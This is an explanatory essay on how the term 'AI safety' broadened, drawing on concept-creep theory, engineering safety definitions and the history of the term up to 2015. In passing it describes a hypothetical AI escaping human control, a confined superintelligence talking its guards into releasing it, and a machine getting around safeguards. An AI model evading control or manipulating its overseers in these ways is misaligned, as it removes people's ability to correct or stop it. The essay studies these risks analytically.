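# What "AI safety" means: how the term broadened and the dispute over its dilution

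## Broadening, dilution and six test cases

AI safety is a field of research, engineering and public policy that aims to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Researchers, funders and policymakers disagree about which harms it covers. Some use the term for work to stop advanced AI from killing everyone. Others use it for many more concerns, including unfair loan decisions, chatbots that upset their users and the range of faces that an image generator draws.

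Two documents show how widely uses of the term differ. In July 2022 OpenAI changed DALL·E 2, its program for generating images from written descriptions. When a user asked for a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter", the program would now generate people who better reflected the diversity of the world's population. The announcement, *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, also lists "other steps to improve our safety systems", such as content filters. The word "other" implies that the change was a safety measure too, although the title mentions bias and safety separately.

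*What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, is at the far end. It defines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match people at most intellectual work, as safe if deploying it carries at most a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. By that standard, no picture of a firefighter could make a system unsafe, and a system with a 40% chance of killing two billion people would pass. The author considers safety in this sense only one part of the problem and prefers the term "alignment", which roughly means getting a system to pursue the goals people intend.

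By March 2024, the two uses of the term were in open dispute. *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* (Albergotti, 2024) collected complaints about the broader use. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about AI for more than a decade, wanted one name for the project of "having AIs not kill everyone" and another for getting banks' AI to make fair loans. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long worked on extinction risk, thought people should name the specific thing that worried them, such as deepfakes. Alondra Nelson, who had led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had argued by contrast that making advanced AI safe also means reducing the risks it poses to human rights, social justice and democracy. The choice of definition can matter for regulation. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* compares Nelson's Blueprint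 with SB 1047, a California bill, and finds that a model could count as safe under the bill and still fall short of the Blueprint.

An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future. A disaster that killed millions would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild. AI ethics is research on harms such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions by AI systems. Trust and safety is the internet industry's name for the teams that police content and conduct on a platform. Brand safety means protecting a company or advertiser from association with offensive or embarrassing content.

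The groups behind these names sometimes misidentify each other. *Alignment and Safety, Part One*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, imagines future historians puzzling over a period in which the ethics people mistook the safety people for accelerationists (who want AI developed faster), while the accelerationists mistook the safety people for ethicists.

### Broadening, dilution and misleading use

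Complaints about the term "AI safety" often run together broadening, dilution and misleading use.

A term broadens when it comes to cover more kinds of things than before. Linguists have long studied this change, usually calling it widening. *A Multidimensional Framework for Evaluating Lexical Semantic Change with Social Science Applications* (Baes, Haslam and Vylomova, 2024) cites the Middle English *dogge*, a standard example taken from the linguist Leonard Bloomfield. The word originally named dogs of one breed but came to name all dogs. English speakers could still single out a breed with words like "mastiff" and "greyhound", so the change caused them little trouble, and it deceived nobody.

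Dilution is broadening that makes a term worse at picking out what its earlier users needed it to identify. A term is therefore always diluted for particular people and purposes. "Awesome" once described things that inspire awe, but it is now a general expression of approval, and a preacher who wants the old sense has to use another word. This dilution is almost complete, but it involves no deception, because people understand that calling a sandwich awesome only expresses approval.

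Earlier users can also lose a word when its meaning narrows. Old English *mete* meant food of every kind, but "meat" now means edible flesh, so it no longer works as the general word for food. People who believe that "AI safety" used to be broad, and that others are now trying to narrow it, have this kind of complaint.

Misleading use occurs when a speaker's choice of word leads hearers to believe something false. A builder who screws a "fire door" sign onto an ordinary wooden door misleads people without broadening or diluting the term. The sign fools them because they still take "fire door" in its strict sense, and it would fool fewer of them if the term were already used loosely. The equivalent accusation in AI is safetywashing, which means presenting work or a company as contributing more to safety than it does.

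Broadening, dilution and misleading use each require different evidence. A historian can show broadening by comparing what people applied the term to in different years. Showing dilution also requires finding out who used the term earlier, what they needed it for, and whether they can still use it for that purpose. Whether a use is misleading depends on what hearers believe. A reader who knows that a company's safety team works on swear words is not misled by the team's name, even if the name is odd.

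Yudkowsky objects mainly to dilution because he thinks different problems need separate names and separate thinking. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, made a separate objection that came closer to alleging deception. He told Albergotti that the confusion of terms was "purposeful" and served people preoccupied with diversity.

This kind of weakening may be measurable. Baes and her colleagues count how often writers put words such as "severe", "serious" or "extreme" in front of a term. If the count rises, they infer that the term alone has lost force. Aguirre expected something similar to happen to "safety" and guessed that the field was near "maximum safety coverage before we start using other adjectives".

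### Concept creep

In *Concept Creep* (2016), Nick Haslam, a psychologist at the University of Melbourne, set out a theory of how concepts of harm broaden. He argued that abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice had all expanded to cover new kinds of harm, which he called horizontal creep, and milder ones, which he called vertical creep.

The meaning of "bullying" has crept both vertically and horizontally. In the 1970s the Norwegian psychologist Dan Olweus defined bullying as behaviour that was intentional, repeated and carried out by someone more powerful than the victim. Later researchers loosened every part of this definition, according to The Conversation's *Do we claim bullying too often?* In this vertical creep, they argued that bullying need not always be intentional or repeated, and they counted differences in popularity or technological savvy as differences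 in power. *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) describes the horizontal creep, in which the word spread from children to adults in workplaces, from intimidation to shunning, and from face-to-face encounters to the internet. In Google's database of books, "bullying" appeared more than three times as often in 2005 as in 1990, while "workplace bullying" was almost unknown before 1990.

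Some of this broadening left Olweus's concept intact. A stronger child who deliberately torments a weaker one by phone, day after day, still meets all of his criteria, so researchers could extend the term to online behavior and still study what he studied. Dropping the criteria made that harder. The Conversation describes a survey which found that young women who had recently experienced bullying were more distressed than those who never had. The researchers asked the women whether they had experienced bullying but didn't define it, so the results show that distress is associated with feeling bullied, and leave open whether bullying in Olweus's sense affects mental health.

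Haslam treats creep as neither good nor bad in itself. Broadening the idea of abuse to include negligent parenting, for example, lets people recognise and address a harm they used to tolerate. The drawbacks he lists include over-sensitivity to minor harms, trivialisation of severe ones, and a habit of sorting the world into victims and villains. Haslam told McBain (2022), in *How “trauma” became a front in the culture war*, that older psychologists loved the paper and younger ones seemed to hate it, because they assumed he was attacking people who use "trauma" broadly. He said he was not, but he did wonder whether calling both an insult and a punch "violence" makes the punch seem less serious.

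His group later tested that worry in five studies with 1,819 American participants (Dakin, McGrath and colleagues, 2023, *Broadened Concepts of Harm Appear Less Serious*). Some participants read about severe examples of workplace bullying, trauma or sexual harassment, some about marginal examples, and some about a mixture. As the researchers predicted, people who had seen marginal examples judged the harm less serious. This is decent evidence that a broad word can cause less alarm. But the studies used short exposures and words that name harms, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to "safety", which names the absence of harm.

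Suspicions of creep are also hard to confirm. Haslam and colleagues report a meta-analysis that pooled studies in which clinicians had diagnosed the same people under successive editions of psychiatry's diagnostic manual. It found no general loosening between 1980 and 2013, contrary to critics' long-standing claim that each edition made it easier to be diagnosed with a mental illness. Some diagnoses, including autism and attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, had clearly widened.

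Baes and colleagues mention three causes of concept creep: a growing cultural sensitivity to harm, a decline in harm that leaves people room to notice milder kinds, and deliberate stretching by campaigners. New technology can also broaden a concept, as when people needed a word for online cruelty. Yudkowsky suspects deliberate stretching in AI. He told Albergotti his guess was that people in the field of AI bias were broadening the vocabulary of work on extinction in order to end that work. The other causes could produce the same broadening without anyone planning it. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) applies Haslam's theory directly to AI safety.

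### Six test cases

Six cases are enough to pull the competing meanings of "AI safety" apart.

1. A self-driving car hits a pedestrian.
2. A bank's model refuses loans unfairly, turning down applicants from one group who are as likely to repay as the applicants it accepts.
3. A chatbot deepens a teenager's depression over months of conversation.
4. An image generator embarrasses its maker with pictures that people find offensive or absurd.
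5. A model helps a novice make a pathogen, by supplying knowledge that the novice lacked.
6. A system escapes human control, so that its operators can no longer correct it or shut it down.

Anyone would call the car case a safety problem in the ordinary sense, because a machine injured somebody while doing its job badly.

Most people would call the bank's refusals unfair or discriminatory, and perhaps illegal, rather than unsafe. In everyday English, an "unsafe" loan is one that the borrower may not repay. The rejected applicants may suffer more than a pedestrian who is only bruised, so people's reluctance to say "safety" here has little to do with how bad the harm is.

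People readily apply the word "safety" to the teenager's case too, helped by familiar phrases like "child safety" and "online safety", and both OpenAI and its critics use it. In August 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens with a promise of "stronger built-in safety protections". The Youth AI Safety Institute ran more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch and rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for everyone under 18. Its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that the chatbot missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that the conversations called for. The testers were playing teenagers, so the result concerns missing protection and doesn't establish whether the chatbot has made any real teenager's depression worse. People would probably hesitate to use the word "safety" if the user were an adult whom a chatbot had left slightly gloomier.

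The best-known example of the embarrassing image generator is Google's Gemini, which drew America's founding fathers as Black in February 2024. Google then stopped Gemini from drawing people. In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), a senior vice president at Google, called the results "embarrassing and wrong" and explained that the company had tuned the product to show a range of people but had failed to allow for requests where a range made no sense. Hardly anyone outside the industry would call this a safety problem rather than a blunder or an insult, but inside the industry the repair looked like safety work. Michigan Public (2024) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, promised staff "robust evals and red-teaming". Evals are tests of what a model does, and red-teaming means deliberately trying to make it misbehave. Developers also use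 these methods to look for dangerous abilities, which may partly explain why "safety" came to cover both kinds of work.

Everyone would agree that the outcome in the pathogen case threatens public safety, but many would call preventing it security because a person intends the harm. Brigitte Nerlich, who describes herself as no AI expert, was struck that AI safety is "not like seatbelts in cars", and in *AI safety* (2024) she suggests gun safety as a closer comparison. A parachute's maker can build it well for its one proper use, but a gun can be used for target practice or murder, and a language model also has both harmless and harmful uses. English speakers do say "gun safety", so preventing the pathogen probably counts as safety too.

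A system that escapes control also counts as a safety problem, at least if it endangers people, much as a tiger loose from a zoo would. If anything, "safety" sounds too mild for something that might kill everyone, since people also use the word about ladders and hot drinks.

In ordinary speech, then, the car, the teenager, the pathogen and the escape count as safety problems, but the bank and the embarrassing pictures do not. Neither camp uses the term this way. People who reserve "AI safety" for very large disasters would include only the pathogen and the escape. At the other extreme, *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) describes the "Safety Conception", under which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. That definition would include the bank, and also the pictures if embarrassment or offence counts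 as harm.

### Two accounts of the history

One account is that for most of a decade "AI safety" was used mainly by a small group of people worried about catastrophe, and that others extended it to bias, content and consumer harms after ChatGPT brought AI to the general public. The other account is that safety work on algorithms always covered many kinds of harm, and that people concerned with advanced future systems have been trying to narrow the term to their own subject.

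Albergotti reports the first as background fact. Nelson gave him the second, in which academic researchers scoped the problem, trust and safety teams at technology companies built on their work, and the term narrowed with the UK's AI Safety Institute in late 2023. ITPro Today's *Doomsday to Utopia* instead starts with practical problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing, which would mean that concerns about extinction and unfair loans both came later.

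## The engineering meaning of safety

Engineers defined safety long before anyone applied the word to chatbots. *Safety aspects* (2014), an ISO/IEC guide for people who draft technical standards, defines it as "freedom from risk which is not tolerable". The wording has hardly changed since 1986, when ISO and IEC, which are international federations of national standards bodies, wrote "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm".

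In engineering, harm means injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a tool that often bruises people may carry as much risk as one that very rarely kills. A risk is tolerable if people accept it in a given context, based on their society's current values.

Under this definition, whether a product is safe depends on who uses it and how. A kitchen knife that is safe for a cook may be unsafe for a toddler. Designers have to consider a product's intended use and its "reasonably foreseeable misuse", such as standing on a chair to change a light bulb. ISO and IEC advise against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective because buyers may take it as a promise that there is no risk. They prefer "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

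Measuring a risk is separate from deciding whether to accept it. Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, treats acceptability as a social question that depends on who bears the risk and what they get in return. Habli wants the people affected to help answer it, directly or through trusted representatives such as regulators. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, draw a similar lesson from Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who pioneered the statistical analysis of risk. Starr thought that in a democracy the technologist's role ends with quantifying the risk. For nuclear power, Starr recommended an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in everyday life.

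Industrial standards turn these ideas into procedures. IEC 61508 covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems that perform safety functions, and ISO 26262 adapts it for road vehicles. Compliance often serves as evidence that a company has met its legal duties.

### A self-driving taxi in numbers

Suppose a company runs 1,000 self-driving taxis in a city of a million people. The figures below are invented, but the steps follow the elements of risk that ISO/IEC list.

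| Element of risk | Assumption | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to the hazard | A pedestrian steps in front of each taxi 50 times a year | 50,000 encounters |
| Hazardous event | The taxi fails to notice 1 pedestrian in 1,000 | 50 unnoticed pedestrians |
| Chance of avoiding harm | 9 out of 10 unnoticed pedestrians get out of the way | 5 collisions |
| Severity | 1 collision in 5 kills the pedestrian | 1 death |

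One death a year in a city of a million is far below Starr's limit for nuclear power. But the city council doesn't have to use that limit, and it may feel that pedestrians get little from the taxis in return for the danger. If it will tolerate only one death every 50 years from this hazard, the company has to make the risk 50 times smaller.

The company could add a separate emergency brake that fails no more than 2% of the times it is needed. Engineers grade protective functions like this by Safety Integrity Level (SIL). In Khlaaf and Myers West's table, a SIL 1 function fails between 1% and 10% of the times it is needed, so the brake would qualify. If the council tolerated only one death in 5,000 years, the company would need SIL 3. ISO 26262 has its own grades for cars, but the reasoning is similar.

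The calculation assumes that the brake and the taxi's main sensors fail for different reasons. The result also depends on the weather. If the taxis miss one pedestrian in 100 in fog, a fleet that drove only in fog would kill someone every five years on average, even with the brake. The same taxi is safe in clear weather and unsafe in fog. The company could fix this without changing the software by keeping the fleet in the garage on foggy days.

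The company would set all this out in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The British nuclear industry came up with the idea more than sixty years ago. The main claim might be that the taxis are acceptably safe on this city's streets in clear weather. Claims about the sensors, the brake and the fog rule would support it, each with its test results, so that an inspector could challenge any one of them. In the safety case, the company would argue that the taxis meet the limit, which the council sets separately.

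The company might also point out that human drivers kill more pedestrians. Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as the threshold for safety-critical systems, because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do. That is a good reason to study the taxi's failures separately, but a city choosing between self-driving and ordinary taxis would surely still want to know which kind kills fewer people.

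### The six cases and the general-purpose model

The self-driving car that hits a pedestrian is a standard safety problem in the engineering sense. The embarrassing pictures are not, and neither are the bank's unfair refusals, because losing the chance of a loan is not an injury or damage to property.

The case of the depressed teenager is harder to classify. Fearnley and Habli say that engineers have traditionally counted severe psychological injury, such as trauma, as harm to health. Yet they list a chatbot that causes depression as an example of how the concept of safety has grown. The ISO/IEC definition covers damage to health without limiting it to physical health, and under the guide, drafters should allow for consumers who are vulnerable because of their age. A teenager's serious depression would probably count as harm under that wording, but an adult feeling slightly low for an evening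 would not.

The harm in the pathogen case clearly qualifies, but Habli explains that engineers treat malicious harm as a security event and only unintended harm as an accident. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) draws the same distinction but defines AI security as resistance to attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. A novice who gets help from a model just by asking hasn't attacked it. Foreseeable misuse might cover the novice, although the ISO/IEC guide's examples of users are children, elderly people and people with disabilities, not terrorists.

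A system that escapes control and kills people also causes the most traditional kind of harm, but the risk is hard to estimate. Although the company can fill in every row of the taxi table by counting something, nobody has a comparable record of irreversible escapes.

General-purpose models are hard to assess even for ordinary harms. In the ISO/IEC procedure, assessors identify the likely users, the intended use and the foreseeable misuse before looking for hazards, but Habli observes that developers of large language models often deliberately avoid specifying a purpose. A hospital that uses such a model to sort patients by urgency has a purpose, but it usually can't examine the model or its training data closely enough to estimate how often the model will make a dangerous mistake.

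Khlaaf and Myers West compare this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design against particular requirements. They think judging a model's fitness for military command by its scores on puzzles and other generic tasks is as misguided as certifying vehicles in general would be.

### "Safety revisionism"

Khlaaf and Myers West, of the AI Now Institute, go further and accuse AI companies and safety organisations of "safety revisionism", by which they mean adopting the vocabulary of safety engineering while replacing its methods with vaguer ones. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, for example, uses a safety case to help set a target for how robust a model's protections should be. An engineer would expect a public decision about tolerable risk to set the target first, and would then use the safety case to show that the system meets it.

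The term "red-teaming" has changed in a similar way. In cybersecurity it means a staged attack that tests whether an organisation can detect and respond to a real one. AI developers often red-team a model without considering a particular use. Khlaaf and Myers West also complain that companies promise their models will not cause a large-scale catastrophe without giving a probability or defining "catastrophe". They fear that officials who manage military risks will hear familiar terms and approve systems that have never met the usual standards.

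Part of this complaint is that dilution has made it hard for safety engineers to make themselves understood. Khlaaf and Myers West cite US Vice President JD Vance, who said that the AI future would be won by building things like reliable power plants, not by "hand-wringing about safety." They reply that safety engineering helps make power plants reliable.

One answer to their wider criticism is that the old methods suited simpler systems. As Fearnley and Habli point out, a nuclear plant was largely a closed system with well-understood ways of failing. They warn that a definition tied strictly to traditional safety science may miss real harms from advanced AI. The problem is worse for unprecedented disasters, because nobody can run 50,000 trials to measure how often a system escapes.

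Nuclear engineers had too few meltdowns to calculate the risk from past accidents, so they estimated it by combining the failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. A lack of precedent therefore doesn't by itself make a risk impossible to analyse. But nobody has comparable failure rates for the parts of a neural network, and until someone finds a substitute, AI developers may be unable to meet demands for traditional risk estimates.

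The charge of revisionism seems strongest where a company wants to sell a model to an army or a hospital, because the buyer has a definite use and established standards to apply. It is a weaker reason for leaving loss of control out of safety altogether, because Khlaaf and Myers West themselves define safety as preventing a system from affecting its surroundings in hazardous ways, including ways that result from the system's intent. Safety engineers are also unsure how far to extend their field. Habli and McDermid (2024) ask whether it can realistically address the less tangible moral, social and economic harms that AI causes.

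### Concept creep from an engineering baseline

Unlike Khlaaf and Myers West, who see a takeover, Fearnley and Habli see concept creep and attribute it partly to the technology. AI systems now converse with people, adapt to them and reach enormous numbers of users, so they can cause harms that older machines could not.

The paper uses the engineering meaning of safety as its starting point for showing how the concept has grown. It argues that many researchers regard AI safety as an extension of safety science and borrow its methods. It adds that recognised industrial standards already use that field's definition of safety, and that engineers broadly agree on what the word means, which makes later changes easier to spot.

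From this baseline, they find that safety has crept horizontally to cover systemic injustice, meaning unfairness that social structures maintain. Their examples include biased hiring and lending, and propaganda that weakens trust in democratic institutions. In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, called for an "expansive" definition of AI safety and included poor labour practices among AI's suppliers in its list of relevant harms.

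Existential risk is the other horizontal addition. Measured against the engineering meaning, the catastrophic meaning of "AI safety" is also a product of concept creep, which is awkward for people who want to protect that meaning and complain that fairness and bias have diluted the term.

Fearnley and Habli argue that existential risk is a new kind of concern because it includes the loss of human agency and of humanity's ability to create value and meaning. This reasoning suits a future in which people survive but machines make all the important decisions, but it is less convincing for extinction, since engineers already rank death as the most serious harm. Extinction is new in its scale and in the difficulty of gathering evidence about it.

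They also find vertical creep, an expansion towards milder harms to emotional wellbeing. Some researchers want safety tests for language models to cover mental health, offensive language and hate speech. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that cause psychological harm, and some scholars think the term should include effects on general mental health.

Fearnley and Habli trace much of this vertical creep to concern for vulnerable users, who may suffer badly from something that hardly affects anyone else. But if the harm to those users is severe, engineers may have kept their old threshold and applied it to more fragile people, as toy-safety standards already do for children.

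Fearnley and Habli see benefits in creep. A broader concept encourages developers to consider more kinds of harm and how they interact. It also pushes the people who write safety cases to spell out which harms they mean and whom they are protecting, although Fearnley and Habli present this mainly as an opportunity.

John Tasioulas, who directs an AI ethics institute at Oxford, complained that the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI summit stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Albergotti asked readers to imagine the US workplace safety agency also having to prevent discrimination and retain workers who had been laid off. Other researchers dislike the inclusion of existential risk because they don't want people to associate their work with movements such as effective altruism and longtermism, which stresses the importance of the far future. Fearnley and Habli take no position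 on whether the broadening has been good overall, but they add that merging safety with ethics can make it harder to assign responsibility or to notice when goals conflict.

They compare the definition that safety engineers use with recent statements by AI researchers, institutes and governments. The comparison clearly shows that the groups use the word "safety" differently, but it is weaker evidence that any one group changed its usage over time.

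### Would another baseline reverse the story?

Lin and colleagues instead trace the field called "AI safety" to worries about AGI that became prominent in the mid-2000s, and say the term later broadened to cover many other harms. *What Is AI Safety?* mentions a researcher who still uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. With that starting point, the escaped system looks like the original concern and even the car crash looks like a later addition.

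The choice of baseline therefore determines whether existential risk is part of the original meaning or a late addition. The bank's unfair loans are a late addition under either baseline. They belong to the original meaning only if safety covered social harms from the start, as Nelson maintains.

The fear behind the catastrophic meaning is old. Tech Policy Press traces it to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who warned in 1960 that increasingly capable machines could come to dominate people. But Wiener, as quoted there, mentions "catastrophe" and not "safety", so the quotation doesn't show that the term is equally old.

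Papers from before 2012 are better evidence of what AI researchers meant by "safe". In *Safe expert systems*, Fox (1990) reported growing concern about "catastrophic errors" in medicine and industry by expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's judgement. Fox also reported calls to restrict unsupervised systems where lives were at stake. Fox wanted people to be able to find out why a system had made a mistake, and a skilled supervisor to be able to overrule it where practical. In *Safety in AI decision making and planning systems*, Fox (2001) described a book written with Subrata Das, *Safe and Sound: Artificial Intelligence in Hazardous Applications*. The book grew out of work at a cancer research institute on software for the care of real patients.

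Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, gave "safe" a mathematical definition. They imagined a robot that fills a pothole as instructed but leaves a steamroller on the highway, and a program that frees up disk space by deleting irreplaceable files. To prevent such results, the user gives the agent constraints, such as never deleting a file that has no backup. If *W*₀ is the world at the start and *W*ⱼ is the world after the agent's *j*th action, the agent obeys a constraint *C* if every instance of *C* that is true in *W*₀ is still true in *W*ⱼ, for every *j*. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed at the start, but it must not add any. An agent is "safe" if it guarantees to obey all such constraints.

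Before the program adds an action to its plan, it checks each of the action's effects against every constraint. If deleting a file would break one, the program can copy the file to tape first, or reject the deletion and look for another way to free up space. If there is no other way, it has to disobey the user. Weld and Etzioni assumed a simplified world in which the program knows everything relevant and nobody else changes anything.

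Their definition differs from the engineering one because it includes no probabilities and no tolerable level of risk. It is closer to later work on alignment, since the danger is a machine that carries out an order in a way its owner did not want.

Other researchers tried to extend such guarantees to systems that learn. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents*, first published in 2000, Gordon (2011) used software to search every state that an agent's plan could reach and check that none broke the rules. Repeating this search whenever the agent learned something could take too long, so Gordon proved that certain kinds of learning are "safe", meaning that a rule the plan obeyed beforehand will still hold afterwards. For other kinds, Gordon developed faster ways to recheck the plan, one of which was up to half a billion times faster than the standard method. In *Lyapunov Design for Safe Reinforcement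 Learning*, Perkins and Barto (2002) had a program learn by trial and error when to switch between controllers that they had designed to be safe under any pattern of switching.

The closest match to the engineering meaning comes from Kurd and Kelly at the University of York, where Fearnley and Habli also work. In *Establishing Safety Criteria for Artificial Neural Networks*, written in the early 2000s, they noted that industry generally limited neural networks to giving advice in safety-critical settings, because nobody had produced a convincing argument that the networks were safe. They outlined a safety case for a network that is "acceptably safe" for a specified function. It would have to show that the network had learned the right function, behaved predictably, coped with faulty inputs and produced no hazardous outputs. They suggested that this would be easier to argue if the network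 learned during development but not after deployment.

So the engineering meaning of safety, including the idea of a safety case, had reached AI research about a decade before 2012. That supports Fearnley and Habli's choice of baseline, but it doesn't show that the people who later made "AI safety" a familiar phrase took it from the engineers.

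## How "AI safety" became the name for catastrophic concern, 2012 to 2016

In 2011 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told a philosophy conference in Greece that machine ethics research was misguided in trying to get machines to make moral decisions. His paper, *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, instead proposed "a new science of safety engineering". It challenged scientists to build systems that could prove they were safe, even while redesigning themselves.

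Yampolskiy then expanded the paper with Joshua Fox of the Singularity Institute, which Yudkowsky and two colleagues had founded in 2000 to create a benevolent AI. (John Fox, who worked on medical software, is a different person.) The expanded paper, *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012), called the new field "AI Safety Engineering".

### What the new field borrowed

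Yampolskiy and Fox cite Gordon's work as a start on the problem of making machines safe, and they list Weld and Etzioni among the responses to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. But most of their practical proposals come from biology, medicine and computer security. Biologists meeting at Asilomar, California, in the 1970s had agreed to contain recombinant DNA in the laboratory and to avoid certain experiments, such as cloning pathogens. Universities already had boards that reviewed experiments on people, and Yampolskiy and Fox wanted similar boards to judge whether an AI project might lead to AGI. If so, the project could face supervision, funding limits or a ban.

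They also wanted trained "AI safety engineers" to vet the questions people put to a confined superintelligence, a machine far cleverer than any human. Suppose a scientist has devised two possible cures for cancer, and each will take three years to test. The scientist could safely ask the machine which to test first. A wrong answer would delay the cure by three years, but the cure couldn't be a trick, because a human designed it. The reply would also be too short to hide much of a message. Even so, Yampolskiy and Fox considered confinement a stopgap, since a superintelligence might talk its guards into releasing it.

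Safety lost much of its engineering meaning in the move. Yampolskiy and Fox exempt narrow AI, which does one kind of task such as sorting mail or checking spelling, because it poses no existential risk. "The risk from superintelligent machines is extinction, not domination," they write. They expect that a machine with the wrong goals would use up the resources people need to live, without aiming to rule them. Under the ISO/IEC guide, safety depends on whether people will tolerate a risk, whereas Yampolskiy and Fox want safety that is mathematically provable if possible.

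They want proof because they expect such a machine to keep redesigning itself, and the safety mechanism has to still work after thousands of redesigns. Suppose, for illustration, that each redesign has a 99.9% chance of preserving the mechanism. The chance that it survives 1,000 redesigns is then 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance that it survives 3,000 is about 5%. A failure rate of 0.1% would have been more than good enough for the taxi company's emergency brake, but it is far too high here.

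In their view, a brake would not help anyway, because a superintelligence could probably get around any constraint, including the kind of safeguard that Weld and Etzioni designed. The machine needs to have cooperation as a goal and pass that goal on to its successors.

Yampolskiy and Fox admit that nobody knew how to prove this. To verify a successor that reasons by the same logical rules, a machine has to prove that those rules never lead to a false conclusion. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot in general prove this about itself. Software engineers use proofs where they can't tolerate failure, but usually for programs that don't rewrite themselves. The new field therefore had the name of an established discipline but lacked its failure rates, its test results and a working version of its strongest method, proof.

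### Who coined the term

The University of Louisville's *Q&A* (2024) credits Yampolskiy with coining the term "AI safety" in a 2011 publication. The Lifeboat Foundation's *2025 Guardian Award Winner coined the term "AI safety"* (2025) repeats the claim and identifies the publication as the conference paper.

The claim is wrong as stated, because Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin, used "AI safety" three times in an email to two mailing lists on 11 May 2003. In *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis* (Hibbard, 2003), he was arguing with Yudkowsky about whether governments should regulate AI. Yudkowsky had predicted that any rules Congress adopted would not work. Hibbard replied that government workers already regulated nuclear power, and that without a broad political movement "unsafe AI is a sure thing".

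Both men were discussing superintelligence, but Hibbard did not limit his examples of harm to extinction. They included AIs that maximise profits and empower their owners at everyone else's expense, and military AIs that kill large numbers of people.

Hibbard may not have been the first either. He used the phrase without explaining it, and the words are so ordinary that several people could have put them together independently. Yampolskiy has a better claim to the longer "AI safety engineering", because he and Fox introduced it as a new name in their paper, though someone may have used it earlier. They also referred to "a common theme in AI safety research", which suggests they thought such research already existed.

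### From "Friendly AI" to "AGI safety"

The Singularity Institute called its subject "Friendly AI", an idea Yudkowsky had set out in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* in 2001. In January 2013 the institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In hindsight this can look like a move away from science fiction. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* places the change in a period of "separation from transhumanism", the movement to transform human beings through technology.

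MIRI (2013) gave a more mundane reason at the time. Singularity University had acquired the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute had agreed to change its name to avoid confusion between the two. MIRI chose a name that doesn't mention safety, and image did affect the choice. According to MIRI's *March Newsletter* (2013), market research had found that researchers could feel awkward working for an organisation whose name sounded too narrow.

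There is better evidence of why MIRI's staff liked the word "safety" for their research. Luke Muehlhauser, then the executive director, compared several labels in *Some alternatives to "Friendly AI"*. He worried that "ethical AGI" seemed to assume moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. He liked "beneficial AGI" better, but thought it sounded less like "a serious math and engineering discipline" and more like the work of cranks. He called "AGI safety" his "least-disliked term" and wished he knew of a better one.

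The discussion also covered recruitment. MIRI needed brilliant researchers more than technology enthusiasts, and a whimsical home-made name was likely to put those researchers off. People speaking for MIRI also wanted to avoid giving the impression that they hated AI, thought of it as a kind of person or were really moral philosophers.

Muehlhauser's preferred term specified AGI (artificial general intelligence), which limited the subject to very general systems. MIRI (2014) used the same wording in a post on the groundwork for "AGI safety engineering". The post compares AGI with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which could reach its goal from almost any position on the board but could do nothing else. An AGI would pursue its goals just as consistently in almost any surroundings, which would make it unusually useful and unusually hard to keep safe.

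It was easy to drop the G from "AGI safety". *Using theoretical models to plan for AI safety*, a 2014 article, is about AIXI, an idealised agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. With enough computing power, a chess computer could play perfectly by working through every possible sequence of moves. AIXI would do the same for every possible action in every way the universe might be. No real computer could run AIXI, so this "AI safety" research was far removed from the study of crash statistics.

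MIRI also used "AI safety" for existing machines. In *John Fox on AI safety*, Muehlhauser said that Fox had spent years studying "AI safety issues, in particular in medical contexts". Fox said he had once expected software companies to accept a duty of care, as drug companies do, but had found that they put getting and keeping customers first.

When Muehlhauser asked about AGI, Fox treated it as a harder version of the same problem. He said standard hazard analysis was probably enough for simple household robots, but he saw no convincing reason to believe existing techniques could guarantee the safety of a superintelligent doctor. He added that, at least in computational terms, "we are not even clear yet what it means to be 'safe'."

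In June 2015 Nate Soares, who had just replaced Muehlhauser as director, wrote that MIRI studied "technical problems of long-term AI safety". His use of "long-term" suggests that readers did not yet take "AI safety" alone to mean preventing a distant catastrophe.

### "Control" and "robust and beneficial"

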